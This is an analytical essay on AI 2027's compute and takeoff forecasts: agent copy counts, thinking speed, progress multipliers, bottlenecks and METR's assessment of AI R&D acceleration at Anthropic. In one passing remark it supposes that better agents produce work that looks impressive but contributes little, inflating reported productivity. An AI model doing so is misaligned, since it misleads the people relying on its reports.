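Chips run copies much more efficiently in groups than one at a time, because they can load the weights once to produce the next token for every copy in the group. A bigger group produces more text in total, but each copy writes more slowly because the chips also have to load every copy's cache. Memory capacity limits the size of the group, since all the caches have to fit.

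In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) works through both extremes for a chip that the leading AI company might have in 2027. The chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and moves 720 terabytes of data per second, as much as 200 of Nvidia's H100s, the standard AI chip of 2024. The model has 10 trillion parameters, or weights.

To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on each of 1,000 chips:

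- The weights take up 5 terabytes. After setting aside 1.8 terabytes for other uses, each chip has 11 terabytes left for caches.
- A copy with 20,000 tokens of text needs a cache of 25 gigabytes, so each chip has room for 440 copies, and 1,000 chips run 440,000.
- For each round of tokens, a chip moves 5 + 11 = 16 terabytes. It can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

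To make the copies fast, the company instead spreads the model over ten chips and serves only ten copies from them. The ten chips together move 7,200 terabytes per second, and each round requires moving only about 5.3 terabytes, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. But 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies this way. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

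Dean assumes that the chips reach their full advertised bandwidth. When Epoch AI fitted a similar calculation to 111 real tests, it found that chips reached only about 30% of their advertised bandwidth, partly because of communication delays between them. At that rate, each of the 440,000 copies would write about 14 tokens a second. But Dean also leaves out a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single round. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed for a group of a given size, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

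The amount of text each copy must keep in its cache matters more. An agent in the middle of a long project might need 128,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Its cache would take up 160 gigabytes, and the 1,000 chips would have room for about 69,000 copies instead of 440,000, with no gain in speed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI chips, reports that long sessions strain this memory and force companies to move caches to slower memory. Better model designs can shrink the cache. The open model Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 33 kilobytes per token, by Epoch AI's figures, while Dean's imaginary model needs 1,250. Kimi has only a tenth as many parameters, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

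### The agents in the story

Dean expects the leading company to choose something between these extremes. It uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, which amounts to 4,000 of the 2027 chips in the first quarter and 10,000 in the fourth. The model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during the year as algorithms improve.

The table compares this projection with the numbers in the story, and its last column multiplies copies by speed. Dean says 300,000 copies think at around 20 times human speed, and in the projection for early 2027 they write 230 tokens a second. That implies a human rate of 11 or 12 tokens a second, close to the ten words a second in *AI 2027*.

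| Quarter of 2027 | Source | Copies | Speed | Copies × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dean | 300,000 | 230 tokens a second (20× human) | 6 million |
| First | Story, Agent-3 in March | 200,000 | 30× human | 6 million |
| Second | Dean | 400,000 | 290 tokens a second (25×) | 10 million |
| Second | Story, Agent-3 in June | 250,000 | not given | |
| Third | Dean | 500,000 | 360 tokens a second (31×) | 16 million |
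| Third | Story, Agent-4 in September | 300,000 | 50× human | 15 million |
| Fourth | Dean | 600,000 | 430 tokens a second (37×) | 22 million |
| Fourth | Story, Agent-5 in November | 400,000 | not given | |

The story always has fewer copies than the supplement, but where it gives a speed, the copies are faster, and the number of copies multiplied by their speed is almost the same. Both could describe the same hardware, divided differently. Suppose the company divides its 4,000 chips into groups of four and serves 300 copies from each group. Each round moves 12.5 terabytes, and four chips can do that 230 times a second, which gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second each. With groups of six and still 300 copies per group, the company has 200,000 copies at about 345 tokens a second each, or 30 times human speed. The larger groups reach that speed only if six chips can exchange data about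 as easily as four.

The supplement's summary is harder to reconcile with its projection. It describes about a million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. That is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed, more than twice the projection's figure for the fourth quarter. Dividing the same chips differently between copies and speed can't explain the gap, because the summary has both more copies and faster ones. Perhaps the model becomes much more efficient in the last weeks of the year, while the projection gives an average for the quarter. Anyone who quotes Dean on the number of AIs at the end of 2027 should say which figure they mean.

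The speeds in the story also rise after September. Agent-4 works at 60 times human speed by the time it designs Agent-5. In December, officials who talk to Agent-5 get the equivalent of an excellent employee working at 100 times human speed. By mid-2028, a century has passed inside the Agent-5 collective in six months, which is 200 times human speed. On the hardware Dean projects for the fourth quarter, 400,000 copies could average only about 56 times human speed. The company could still give officials a few much faster copies, but running the whole collective at 200 times human speed would require more chips, better chips or a smaller model.

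### Thinking speed and task speed

These multiples all compare how fast a copy produces text or reasoning with how fast a human does. This thinking speed can be very different from task speed, which compares how fast they finish a piece of work.

Suppose an engineer needs ten hours for a job, four for thinking and typing and six for waiting while tests run. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast does the first part in about five minutes, but the tests still take six hours, so its task speed is about 1.6 times the engineer's. If it thought infinitely fast, its task speed would still be below 1.7. It could work on other jobs while it waits, so it would finish many more jobs in a week, but none of them would be ready much sooner.

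If an AI writes three times as much reasoning as a human would need to reach the same conclusion, a thinking speed of 50 is effectively about 17. An AI can also be faster at a task than its thinking speed suggests if it already knows something a human would have to look up. Agent-1, the story's model of early 2026, knows practically every programming language and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly. But it is bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. If it never finishes the game, its speed on that task is zero.

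Public models are much slower than the ones in *AI 2027*. In spot checks from May 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 wrote about 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50 to 60. That is roughly three to five times human thinking speed as *AI 2027* measures it. These numbers don't show how fast the models could run. A company with millions of customers has a good reason to serve many of them on the same chips, but it could have fewer of its own researchers share chips so that each gets faster output.

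### Whether 300,000 copies equal six million researchers

AI 2027 counts the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Four copies therefore do the work of one sped-up coder, and the total is equivalent to 1.5 million coders, not the six million that multiplying copies by speed would give. Similarly, the 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed in the last column of the table are not necessarily equivalent to six million researchers.

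Six million understates the AIs' thinking time, because they can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. At 20 times human speed, 300,000 copies therefore do as much thinking as 25 million full-time employees, though research also requires things other than thinking time.

Copies of one model are likely to have many of the same ideas. If 1,000 copies each choose at random from 1,000 promising experiments, they will cover only about 630 of them, and the rest of their effort will go into repeats. A shared list of who is doing what would fix this, but it wouldn't help once the good ideas had run out. If there are 300,000 copies and only 1,000 experiments worth doing, the other 299,000 copies have to work on worse experiments or help with parts of the good ones.

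The AIs' speed gives them an advantage on work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each of which takes a person a week and can't start until the previous one is finished. Six million people would still need 100 weeks. AIs that think 20 times as fast would need about five weeks, and a single one might be enough. For the same reason, a company with too many copies might prefer fewer, faster ones. Dean expects a slight shift in that direction in 2028, as extra copies become less useful.

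Experiments are the biggest problem with the headcount. Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of 10,000 H100s for research experiments in 2024, or ten chips for each of the 1,000 employees that the supplement assumes. In early 2027, the leading company uses 14% of its compute for experiments, the equivalent of about 980,000 H100s. Shared among six million "researchers", this is about a sixth of a chip each, or 60 times less than in 2024. Most of them would have to wait for chips, run tiny experiments or do work that needs no experiments. Dean doesn't expect the company to use more than 6% of its compute to run copies, because a larger share would provide plenty of labour but leave too few chips to test the results. In the story, the Agent-3 workforce speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold.

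The usefulness of many copies also depends on the quality of their work, although large numbers can sometimes make up for poor quality. Suppose a copy has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem. If a computer can check the answers and the attempts are independent, 300 copies have about a 95% chance of finding a solution. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, the company has 300 answers, about 297 of which are wrong. Choosing a research direction is more like the second case.

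Anyone comparing two scenarios should therefore keep the tier, the number of copies and the speed separate, and multiply copies by speed only to check whether the two descriptions could fit the same hardware.

### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter". On the capability scale, this phrase corresponds roughly to the tier of the best humans and suggests many copies. But the phrase on its own doesn't specify how many, since a country can have fewer than a million people or more than a billion, or how fast they run.

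*AI 2027* borrows the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for June 2027, when OpenBrain has 250,000 copies of Agent-3. That is the population of a very small country, and "geniuses" overstates the copies' ability, because the best humans still have better research taste. The phrase fits September better, when Agent-4 outperforms every human at AI research. A forecaster might have had a country of 50 million geniuses in mind, which is far more than the 300,000 copies in the scenario, but at 50 times human speed those copies do as much thinking as 15 million people.

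Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from Amodei's phrase and estimate how soon AI could supply a country's worth of labour. They count hours of work and leave out genius, so their estimate covers the number of copies but not their capability tier.

### How many agents real chips could run

Li and Bye begin with the projected supply of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because it is the bottleneck in making AI chips. They calculate how many chips that memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent means one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. With today's most capable models, the agents could work as many hours per week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. At 40 hours per employee,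 this would require about 33 million to 167 million agents running day and night.

The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound. The nearly 60-fold range, from 33 million to 1.9 billion, comes largely from the choice of model, so an estimate of how many AIs the world can run should specify the model.

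Dean's figures give a similar total. In the supplement, 600,000 copies run on the equivalent of a million H100s in late 2027, when the world has the equivalent of 100 million. If all of that hardware ran the same number of copies per H100 equivalent, there would be 60 million copies. The agreement is rough, since the two estimates use different models and Dean assumes specialised chips, but the number of agents in the story isn't excessive for the hardware.

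In fact, chips that already existed at the end of 2025 could run a lot of agents. Epoch AI estimated the output of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's supply, if they all served Kimi K2.6, a model about as capable as GPT-5. The answer depends on how much text each request contains:

| Text in each request | Total output per second | Simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
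| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | about 14 million |

Coding agents mostly belong in the lower two rows. A company that had a tenth of these chips and used 6% of its share for its own research could run between about 86,000 and a million agents at roughly three times human speed. That is similar to the number of copies in *AI 2027*, but the agents would be much slower. The company would find it easier to match the number of copies in the story's March 2027 than their speed or skill.

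The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than the usual measure of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw calculation. If both figures are right, the number of agents per unit of compute rose by almost 80%. A projection of the number of copies from raw calculation alone would have missed this increase, so Dean's decision to count memory bandwidth separately now looks like a good one.

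Developers may be able to run more agents than customers will pay for. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new compute served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so there could be a glut of agents. In May, Epoch AI had instead warned of a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. These estimates of demand are mostly extrapolation, whereas the estimates of supply are based on chips that people can count.

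### What outsiders can check

Public data are good enough to test the hardware part of Dean's forecast. The supplement projected that the world would have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which uses earnings reports, company disclosures and media reports, puts the total at more than 15 million. Epoch AI also estimates how much memory bandwidth companies have shipped, by multiplying each chip's sales by its known bandwidth. The bandwidth estimate is less certain for some years because Nvidia reported H100 and H200 sales together, and the two chips have different memory.

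Outsiders can estimate a company's compute if it discloses enough. Epoch AI converted the power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centers into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Dean projected that the leading company would average 1 million H100 equivalents during 2025 and 4 million during 2026, so 1.7 million is plausible, if slightly low, for around the end of 2025.

The number of copies working on AI research inside a company is much harder to check. It depends on the share of compute the company gives them, the size of a model it may never release, and the speed at which it runs the copies. Dean calls the section of the supplement that contains the 6% share "a best guess not an informed forecast". Spending gives a partial clue. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly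 every month. But a researcher can double that figure by running twice as many agents, running the same agents for longer or switching to a more expensive model, and the total doesn't show which happened.

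## How much AI speeds up AI research

The progress multiplier, the last measure on the capability scale, is how many times faster AI software improves with the AIs' help than without it. It is not based on the number of agents, because a company could run a million of them and still not get its next model any sooner if most were waiting for chips or writing code that nobody needed.

### What the multiplier counts

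Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by imagining two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its research and one that doesn't. The multiplier is N if the version without AI help needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the version with it makes in one week. Neither version may add more than about 1% to its compute, so the multiplier excludes progress from bigger datacenters.

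The company without AI help can still experiment on AI models and use them to produce training data, since otherwise it would have little to study. But AIs can't choose its experiments, write the code for them or improve its training methods. Its human staff also keeps growing at the historical rate. Otherwise, the multiplier would rise sharply whenever a real company replaced its researchers with AIs, because there would be hardly any humans left to compare the AIs with.

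*AI 2027* attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms, so speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 5 makes overall progress 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 3 times as fast.

The table gives the median estimates for each tier. The last column is the time humans would need to reach the next tier with no help from AI and no extra compute.

| Tier | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next tier |
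|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, unless the coder is already a SAR |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | |

Calendar time is the human-only time divided by the multiplier. The 19 years between a SAR and a SIAR would take about nine months at a multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this step, so the forecast is a bit under four months. The 19-year estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years.

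### How a 100-fold gain in coding becomes fivefold

By definition, superhuman coders are 30 times as fast as the best human coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the total gain in coding is about 100-fold when the coders' numbers and skill are included. Research speeds up much less, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 comes from combining the gains a company could make if AIs wrote code almost instantly. The biggest gain is from using its chips more flexibly. Suppose the company's most important project gets 20% of the chips. While humans write the code, giving that project all the chips would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often have nothing important to run between experiments. With AIs writing the code, the project could go about five times as fast. They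 guess that this flexibility speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also include a factor of 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments, another of 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and one of 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments. They apply a factor of 0.8 to 1 to account for the blind spots that copies of one model share. Combining these ranges in a statistical model gives 5.8. They settle on 5 and call it "just a guess".

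There is a good reason to distrust this method. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended it to a SAR, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. For the SAR they relied on surveys instead:

- If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have only a thirtieth of the chips per hour of work. From informal polls, they estimate that this cuts progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, which leaves a factor of about 7.
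- Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3.
- Making all of them as good as the company's best adds a factor of 2.5.
- Shared blind spots roughly halve the result, which comes to 26.

A second estimate started from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies and came to 24. Both estimates use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The two highest multipliers also depend on that survey. Respondents thought a company would make 3.25 times as much progress if everyone chose experiments as well as its best researcher instead of its median one. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, so its multiplier is about ten times as high.

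### The bottleneck objection

By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 50 go to coding, 40 to planning and interpreting experiments, and 10 to collecting data from human volunteers. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, the project still takes 50.5 hours, so it goes only about twice as fast. Even if coding, planning and interpretation took no time, collecting the data would still take 10 hours, so the project could go at most ten times as fast.

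*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this to the higher tiers. A multiplier of 2,000 allows at most one hour of unaccelerated work in a 2,000-hour working year. AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and the essay predicts that some of these will take much longer to automate than others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research doesn't have to consist of the same tasks once AIs are doing it. For example, an AI might be unable to carry out experiments any faster but choose experiments from which it learns three times as much. Progress would then triple even though every task took as long as before. The essay answers that this works only when progress is the product of two factors, whereas real research has many parts, and gains in one can't always make up for shortfalls in another. It also predicts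 that AIs will learn to choose better experiments late, after they learn to carry them out.

In the comments, one of the forecasters argued that the estimates already allow for bottlenecks. A commenter pointed out that a SAR would probably have to match the best humans at nearly everything except vision. The essay's author then conceded that the Amdahl argument had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. If a SAR can do every part of a researcher's job, no slow human task remains to limit the pace of research.

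This only partly answers the objection. An AI that is good at every part of the job could take much longer to build, so the objection becomes a reason to expect a SAR later. Researchers would also still have to wait for experiments, which depend on chips. And the objection is strong at the first tier, where the AIs are superhuman only at coding. With a fixed mix of tasks, a 100-fold gain in coding would speed up research fivefold only if coding took up about 81% of the time. The forecast of a fivefold speedup therefore depends on companies reorganizing their research to take advantage of faster coding.

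### Four speed-ups that people confuse

A claim that AI has made a company "twice as productive" could mean any of four things. The last column gives an example of each, using the same invented company.

| Quantity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | How many times faster do engineers produce code? | 8 |
| Labour uplift | How many times faster would the whole staff have to work to do as well without AI? | 2.8 |
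| Software progress multiplier | How many times faster do algorithms improve at fixed compute? | 1.8 |
| Overall pace | How many times faster do the company's AIs improve, with growing compute included? | 1.5 |

The first step assumes that coding was half the job and that AI helps with nothing else. If AI makes coding 8 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8 times. But researchers who can code faster can also try things that used to be too much trouble. Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code always adds value but each addition adds less. This gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times.

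The other two steps use a formula from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood estimates that software progress grows with labour uplift to the power of 0.55 and with experiment compute to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood also attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3).

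The exponents are uncertain. Redwood considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a labour uplift of 4 gives an overall pace between 1.3 and 2.1. The distinction between the last two rows also matters, because by this formula doubling software progress takes a labour uplift of about 3.5, while doubling the overall pace takes 5.3.

A labour uplift of 4 is equivalent to everyone thinking, typing and holding meetings four times as fast. This is worth much more than having four times as many employees, because new employees have to coordinate with the old ones and many research steps can't happen in parallel. Labour uplift also differs from the time saved on current tasks. If a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, AI has saved a week only if the researcher would otherwise have built the chart by hand. METR (2026)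 therefore tried to measure both how much more value people created with AI and how much faster they worked when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April.

### Trials, surveys and lines of code

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known measurement of how much AI speeds up coding. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the open-source developers' tasks. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recounts that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when in fact it had made them about 20% slower. This is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. But the result is a poor guide to what AI does for an AI company's staff in late 2026, because the models were from early 2025 and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with AI.

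METR repeated the trial with newer tools and found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, figures that Lifland and colleagues cited in August 2026. But METR doesn't trust this result. In a statement reposted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, it explains that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. If AI made half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast, but the first half refused to take part, METR would measure a speedup of only 1.1 times.

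Anthropic surveys its own staff on how much AI speeds up their work. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, according to Lifland and colleagues, who treat the answers as estimates of coding uplift. In another survey of heavy users, from November 2025, the median uplift was 2 and the mean was above 3. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a researcher who suspected that those figures were inflated.

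In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of the employee survey, and warned that people find survey questions like these hard to answer accurately. Redwood complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what employees meant by a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood itself guessed, with low confidence, that labour uplift at the time was 1.55.

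The growth in the reported gains may be better evidence than their size. If employees always report twice the true gain, a rise in the reported gain from 0.25 to 3 still means the true gain grew twelvefold. This reasoning fails if the exaggeration has also grown, which is possible because better agents make it easier to produce work that looks impressive but contributes little.

Uplift can also be estimated from the amount of code produced, which doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using the same Cobb-Douglas calculation as in the table, Kwa converted this into a labour uplift of 2.8. The estimate hardly changed when he tried a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, an eightfold increase in output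 requires a huge gain in coding speed, which frees a lot of time for other work. A smaller gain is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend more of their time coding.

The strictest form of the bottleneck objection holds that code is useful only in fixed proportion to other work. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time before AI. Then even instant coding would only double the amount of useful code, because researchers could at most double their other work. Code output grew eightfold, so either this form of the objection is wrong for this company or much of the new code is of little use.

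Some of the extra code is surely wordiness. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.8 times as wordy as the old, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central figure, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

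### What AIs can do in research

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its agents finish. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments.

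A November report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), breaks down how often the agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Research tasks | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

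The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

The speedup from a 46% success rate depends on how long people spend checking and redoing the agents' work. For example, a team might have 100 tasks of three hours each, or 300 hours of work. If agents finish 46 of them, people redo the other 54 from scratch, and checking takes 15 minutes per task, the team spends 187 hours and is 1.6 times as fast. The gain would be larger if the failed attempts left useful code behind, and it could disappear if the errors were hard to spot. This estimate also excludes the work of deciding which tasks were worth doing.

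*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of that skill by giving AIs and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AIs and experts only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so that the test would measure judgment separately from coding. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and their best attempt became the human baseline.

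The score is the compute the expert needed to reach a result divided by the compute the AI needed, so if the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the AI used 20, the AI scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

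This result matters because faster coding can't remove the bottleneck of running experiments. An AI that can get the same information from half the chip time in effect doubles its company's experiment compute. If a score of 2.3 held for all of a company's experiments, Redwood's exponent of 0.45 implies that software progress would be roughly 1.45 times as fast.

It probably doesn't hold for all of them. The problems came with a clear score and quick tests, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, although finding a problem worth solving is a large part of research taste. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the scores of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also labelled 540 of the AIs' final submissions and found none with a structural component new to the literature. (The human experts didn't produce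 one either.)

When chip time isn't counted, the quality of the AIs' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, and this growth didn't accelerate. So newer models match an expert's result much sooner, but their ability to surpass it is improving far more slowly. Matching experts sooner is useful for a company short of chips, but it is weaker evidence that AIs will soon make discoveries human researchers couldn't.

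### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests like these don't show how much faster a real company's models improve. METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people had access to internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

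The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

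*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this rise. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Readers who doubt that AIs can get around a chip shortage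 therefore have little analysis to dispute.

In an earlier case, redaction removed Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In August, the company said publicly that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

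### From a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.7

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress, so AI's contribution isn't 80% of 2. If the doubling is split into two factors that multiply to 2, AI contributes 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Splitting the extra progress by addition gives a similar figure for AI, 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

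METR's range makes a much bigger difference. If the 80% figure is right, an overall pace of 1.3 means that AI contributes a factor of only 1.2, while a pace of 3 means it contributes 2.4. The AI Futures Project took 1.7 as its central figure, which put Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* and led the group to move its forecasts earlier.

The 1.7 multiplier is for the overall pace of AI progress, so it isn't directly comparable to the tiers' multipliers of 5 and 25, which are for software progress. An overall multiplier of 1.7 implies a software multiplier of 2.4 if algorithms account for half of AI progress, or about 2 if they account for two thirds. Both are well below the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder.

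The implied labour uplift is much higher. With Redwood's constants, an overall pace of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons that if AI roughly doubles the overall pace, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour uplift has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month to keep the pace steady. After several months, the necessary uplift might be about 10.

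Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report a labour uplift of about 12. These reports are weak evidence because people have misjudged their own speed in the past. Only months earlier, Redwood guessed 1.55 and Kwa guessed 2.5, though Kwa's figure covered only coding agents. Either labour uplift at Anthropic rose extremely quickly during 2026, or at least one of these estimates is far off.

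## From the scale to dates

Converting tiers and multipliers into dates also requires estimates of how much research separates each tier from the next and when the first tier arrives. *AI 2027* forecasts these separately. Its takeoff supplement assumes that the first superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and calculates when the later tiers arrive.

### The takeoff calculation

The four years of human-only work between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier rises exponentially from 5 to 25, growing by the same percentage with each unit of progress. For H years of human-only work and a multiplier that rises from m₀ to m₁, this gives

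time = H / ln(m₁/m₀) × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁)

For the first gap, that is 4/1.61 × (0.2 − 0.04), or about 0.40 years. The first two years' worth of work takes 3.3 months and the last two years' worth takes 1.5 months, because the AIs improve along the way. The same formula applies to the gaps to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and to superintelligence (ASI).

| Gap | Human-only work | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Published median | Published 80% interval |
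|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years | 0 to 0.95 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years | 0.04 to 56 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years | 0.01 to over 100 years |

The first row differs from the published median because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. Including that chance lowers the median amount of work to about 3.4 years, and the formula then gives 0.34.

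The published medians for the gaps add up to about nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, as in the story. The supplement's median date is later, April 2028, because the distributions have long tails. A long delay in any one gap delays superintelligence, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the medians.

Exponential growth of the multiplier is a simplification that shortens the forecast considerably. If the multiplier rose only when each new tier arrived, the three gaps would take 0.8, 0.76 and 0.38 years, almost two years in total instead of ten months. The simulation also uses fixed multipliers and assumes no growth in compute, both of which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as limitations. If every multiplier were half as large, the takeoff would take twice as long.

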